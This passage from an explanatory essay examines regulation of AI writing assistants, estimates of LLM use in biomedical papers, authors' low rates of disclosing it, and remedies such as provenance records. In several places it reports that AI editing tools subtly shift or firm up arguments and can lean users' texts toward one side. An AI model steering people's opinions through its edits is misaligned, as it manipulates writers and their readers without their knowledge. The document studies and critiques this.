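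The duty to tell readers has a different exception. According to the text quoted by Tsirtsis and colleagues, nobody has to disclose AI use if the content has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, the local paper could use a model to rewrite its own report on the Mill Street trial without telling readers, as long as an editor reads the result and the paper takes responsibility for it.

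The case for this exception is reasonable, since newspaper readers already rely on editors and someone is liable if the report is wrong. But the exception treats human review as a safeguard against whatever the model did, and the writers Röttger and colleagues studied mostly left the AI text as it was. An editor who never saw an earlier draft is even less likely to notice that the model has made an argument firmer.

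### Does the law miss small shifts of opinion?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that it does. They go through the other parts of the AI Act that might apply to models whose edits lean to one side. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they tested them and tell other companies about the models' limitations, but it's unclear whether they must test for leanings in edited text. Developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slight lean would qualify, because the Act's examples are more serious, such as illegal content or disinformation. Stricter rules also apply to systems meant to influence elections, but a tool for improving posts isn't meant to do that.

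The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, looks more promising. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must investigate and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues again doubt that a judge would count biased edits, which need not contain anything false, as such a risk. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against large American companies. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* states its conclusion more firmly than the legal analysis does.

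A regulator could read the AI Act differently. One of its explanatory passages, which the paper quotes in a footnote, lists "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among the systemic risks. The regulator could argue that a model poses such a risk if hundreds of millions of people use it and it measurably leans to one side on abortion or gun control. Tsirtsis and colleagues also accept that the Act could apply if someone showed that the design of these systems influences opinion or votes.

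Much of the gap is therefore a lack of evidence, since nobody has measured such an influence on a real platform. The Digital Services Act could help researchers measure it, because it gives approved researchers a right to data from large platforms for studying systemic risks. That data would be less useful for posts that people edit in a separate chatbot and paste in, because the platform may have no record of the edit.

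### How many scientists use AI to write

To check whether scientists follow disclosure rules, researchers need to know how many use AI. They can estimate this from vocabulary without identifying which papers used it. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues did this for abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. They took words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release and compared their frequency with the frequency predicted from earlier years.

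The reasoning is easiest to see with a list of such words. Let p be the share of abstracts that contain at least one of them, q the share that would have done so without AI, and r the share among abstracts written with AI. If f is the share of abstracts written with AI, then

p = (1 − f) × q + f × r

and so

f = (p − q) / (r − q)

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted abstracts contain at least one of the words that models overuse, but it can't be more than 100%. The share of all abstracts that involved AI must therefore be at least as large as the increase in the share containing one of those words. If 10% of abstracts would normally contain one and 25% do, then at least 15% involved AI. Kobak and colleagues used this method to estimate that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

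The estimate is a minimum because AI-edited abstracts don't always contain a telltale word. But it could still be too high if scientists have started using these words in their own writing, as people may have done in everyday speech, because the formula would count that change as AI help.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), a newer study by some of the same researchers, examined the full texts of open-access biomedical papers. By the end of 2025, 89% had an excess of vocabulary associated with language models, a far higher figure than in the earlier study. Adoption had grown since 2024, and a full paper has many more places than an abstract for this vocabulary to appear, so one polished paragraph in the discussion may be enough to produce an excess.

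AI detectors find much less AI use. In *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), Richard She of Nanyang Technological University ran the Pangram detector on thousands of biomedical papers. It classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of those from 2025. The results could differ because most scientists use AI to polish sentences and far fewer use it to write whole passages, or because the vocabulary method counted many scientists who had picked up the words without using AI. The true share of papers with some AI help is probably well above 12%, but the 89% figure depends on how much scientists' own vocabulary has changed.

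### How many disclose it

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) can compare AI use with disclosure in the same manuscripts because it asks authors about AI when they submit. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran the AI detector Pangram on submissions to AACR's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

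A further analysis covered 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025. Pangram flagged the abstract in 36% of them (about 2,580), while authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of all manuscripts (about 650). Even if every disclosure came from a flagged manuscript, about three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no disclosure. The real share is probably higher, because some authors who disclosed AI use will have used it too lightly for the detector to flag.

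False alarms are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Pangram's own researchers put its accuracy at 99.85%. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-written abstracts, many times the error rate they report, that would account for fewer than 150 of the 2,580. The result still covers only one field, one detector and the text of abstracts.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) reports the lowest disclosure rate, about 0.1%. He and Bu found that 70% of 5,114 journals had an AI policy, usually one requiring disclosure. They then searched the full texts of 164,000 papers and found that only 76 of the roughly 75,000 published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use.

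That denominator includes papers whose authors didn't use AI, and papers from early 2023, when few people did. A text search can also miss disclosures that are worded unusually or appear only in the cover letter. But generous corrections for these problems don't change the conclusion. Even if only 10% of the authors used AI (7,500 papers) and the search found only one disclosure in ten (for a true total of 760), about 90% of the papers written with AI would still have no disclosure.

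Disclosure is somewhat more common on submission forms. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) cites two research letters that found 3.3% to 5.7% of authors at JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed AI use, and says this is likely an undercount. At the JAMA Network, 68% of those who disclosed had used AI to correct or refine their language.

| Source | Papers examined | Signs of AI use | Authors who disclosed it |
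|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts from 2024 | At least 13.5% | Not measured |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, end of 2025 | 89% | Not measured |
| Nanyang Technological University | Biomedical papers from 2025 | 12.4% | Not measured |
| AACR | Manuscripts submitted in early 2025 | 36% | 9% |
| JAMA Network and BMJ | Submitted manuscripts | Not measured | 3.3–5.7% |
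| He and Bu | Papers published since 2023 | Not measured in the same papers | 0.1% |

Disclosure was far more common in submitted manuscripts than in the published papers that He and Bu searched, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ in field and date. A simple explanation is that authors are more likely to mention AI when they have to answer a question about it than when they have to remember a policy, and some of what they tell the journal may never reach readers.

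Some writers who don't disclose AI help break no rule. A scientist who used a model to fix grammar in a paper for an Elsevier journal did not have to declare it, but the paper might still contain words that count as signs of AI. The gap between 89% and the disclosure rates therefore overstates the number of violations. The AACR result is better evidence of rule-breaking because the publisher required disclosure and the detector looked for generated text.

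He and Bu also found that AI use grew just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one, which they take as a sign that the policies have failed. The finding shows that the policies haven't discouraged AI use, but most of them only call for disclosure, and a disclosure rule could succeed without reducing use. The tiny number of disclosures is much stronger evidence of failure.

### Why authors stay silent

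Authors may not know whether they have anything to declare. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to revise or edit a text but not when they use it to check grammar. A chatbot can do both in response to a single request. Editors' expectations also differ, and according to *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, authors in health education risk their reputations if they disclose inappropriately.

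Some authors know what the rule requires and ignore it. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 Nature survey of 5,000 researchers. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they hadn't but would be willing to. The true share who have done it is probably higher than 17%, since people tend to under-report breaking rules.

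Writers may also fear that being honest about AI use will count against them. Matsubara notes that journals rarely explain how they use a disclosure when judging a paper. An author might worry that a reviewer will mark down well-written prose after learning that a model helped. A scientist who writes awkward English without AI might worry that the journal will wonder why they didn't use it.

Experiments support the first of these worries. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on trust in people and organizations that admitted using AI, including professors, analysts, job supervisors and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't, even when the disclosure was worded more softly or was compulsory. The researchers' explanation is that people see using AI as less legitimate because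 it departs from how the work ought to be done.

In the trust game run by Röttger and colleagues, where readers did not know about the AI, its help slightly increased trust. The experiments differ too much to compare the sizes of the effects, but together they suggest that writers have an incentive to hide AI help, because the assistant's prose benefits them and disclosing its source hurts them.

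Schilke and Reimann also found that people are trusted even less when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. That gives writers a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a writer by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. For light polishing, the chance is close to zero, because vocabulary can reveal AI use across thousands of papers but can't prove it in a single paper.

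Journals have responded by raising the penalty. Besides the ICMJE's warning about misconduct, COPE's revised guidelines list undisclosed AI use as a form of misrepresentation that should lead to retraction, according to Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement*. Editors can't retract every paper that AI polished without disclosure unless they are willing to put a large part of the recent literature at risk. If they reserve retraction for serious cases, most authors have little to fear, just as academics who signed ghostwritten papers had little to fear.

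The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal are trying to make it easier for authors to disclose AI use. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, announced in November that every published paper must carry an explicit statement on AI, and that there should be no "penalty" for using it. If every paper has a statement, disclosing no longer makes an author stand out. An author who wants to hide AI use also has to write a false statement, which is harder to excuse than omitting one. The policy is too new to show results, and editors can't promise that readers or reviewers will accept AI use as readily as they do.

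### Beyond a one-line statement

A more detailed statement would help readers most when the author already wants to be open. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the publishers' association STM, proposes standard categories and suggests that in ambiguous cases authors name the tool and describe what they did with it. Readers could then tell whether the tool corrected a comma or drafted an argument. But the statement wouldn't reveal a change that the author missed, and readers would still have to trust the author.

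Tracked changes address that problem by showing the writer what the model altered. They work best for light edits, because a lost "perhaps" is easy to overlook among many other markings. A list of changed claims might be more useful. Kaliutau's checklist helped models catch such changes, but nobody has shown that it works as well for people. Readers learn about the changes only if the writer passes them on.

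Saved prompts and drafts are mainly useful for checking whether a writer had undeclared AI help. Elsevier now tells authors to keep a separate record of which model they used and how, and to be able to show it if an editor asks. The record may include logs, prompts, the model's output and tracked changes. One passage in Springer Nature's guidance goes further and asks authors to declare prompts and dates of use in the manuscript itself. Such records can settle a dispute about who wrote what. Neither publisher offers evidence that keeping them makes authors more honest, and an editor has little reason to ask for them unless something already looks wrong.

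Records of AI use could also make honest disclosure statements more accurate. People in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues often forgot within a week which ideas were the AI's, and many papers take months to write. An author with a record could look up what the model suggested instead of guessing.

A provenance record does this automatically. As the writer works, the software logs which words they typed, which they pasted in and which came from a suggestion. It is the only one of these methods that suits inline suggestions, where no earlier draft exists. If the record is attached to the text, readers and editors can see it too, so it can address both unmarked changes and undeclared help.

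But such a record tracks only words, so it can miss ideas that came from the assistant. Someone who reads a suggestion, rejects it and then makes the same point in their own words would appear to have written the passage unaided. So would someone who retypes a chatbot's answer from another screen. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistant changed what people argued, yet the record would have shown no suggested text in most of their sentences. A complete log would also have to include the suggestions shown on screen, and many writers would object to having their hesitations recorded.

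The shopkeeper could not learn from any of these records that a model tends to push every letter in the same direction. To show that, the company that makes the tool would have to test its edits and publish the results, such as how far the edits move texts written for and against gun control. Tsirtsis and colleagues have shown that outsiders can run such tests, so a developer could too. Developers would need to repeat the tests for each new version and have human readers check the results.

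Publishing an assistant's lean probably wouldn't protect individual writers much, since warnings have done little to help them so far. It would be more useful to organizations that choose an assistant for many people, such as newspapers, universities and platforms. They can compare tools, refuse one that leans too far, or ask the developer to fix it before anyone starts writing.
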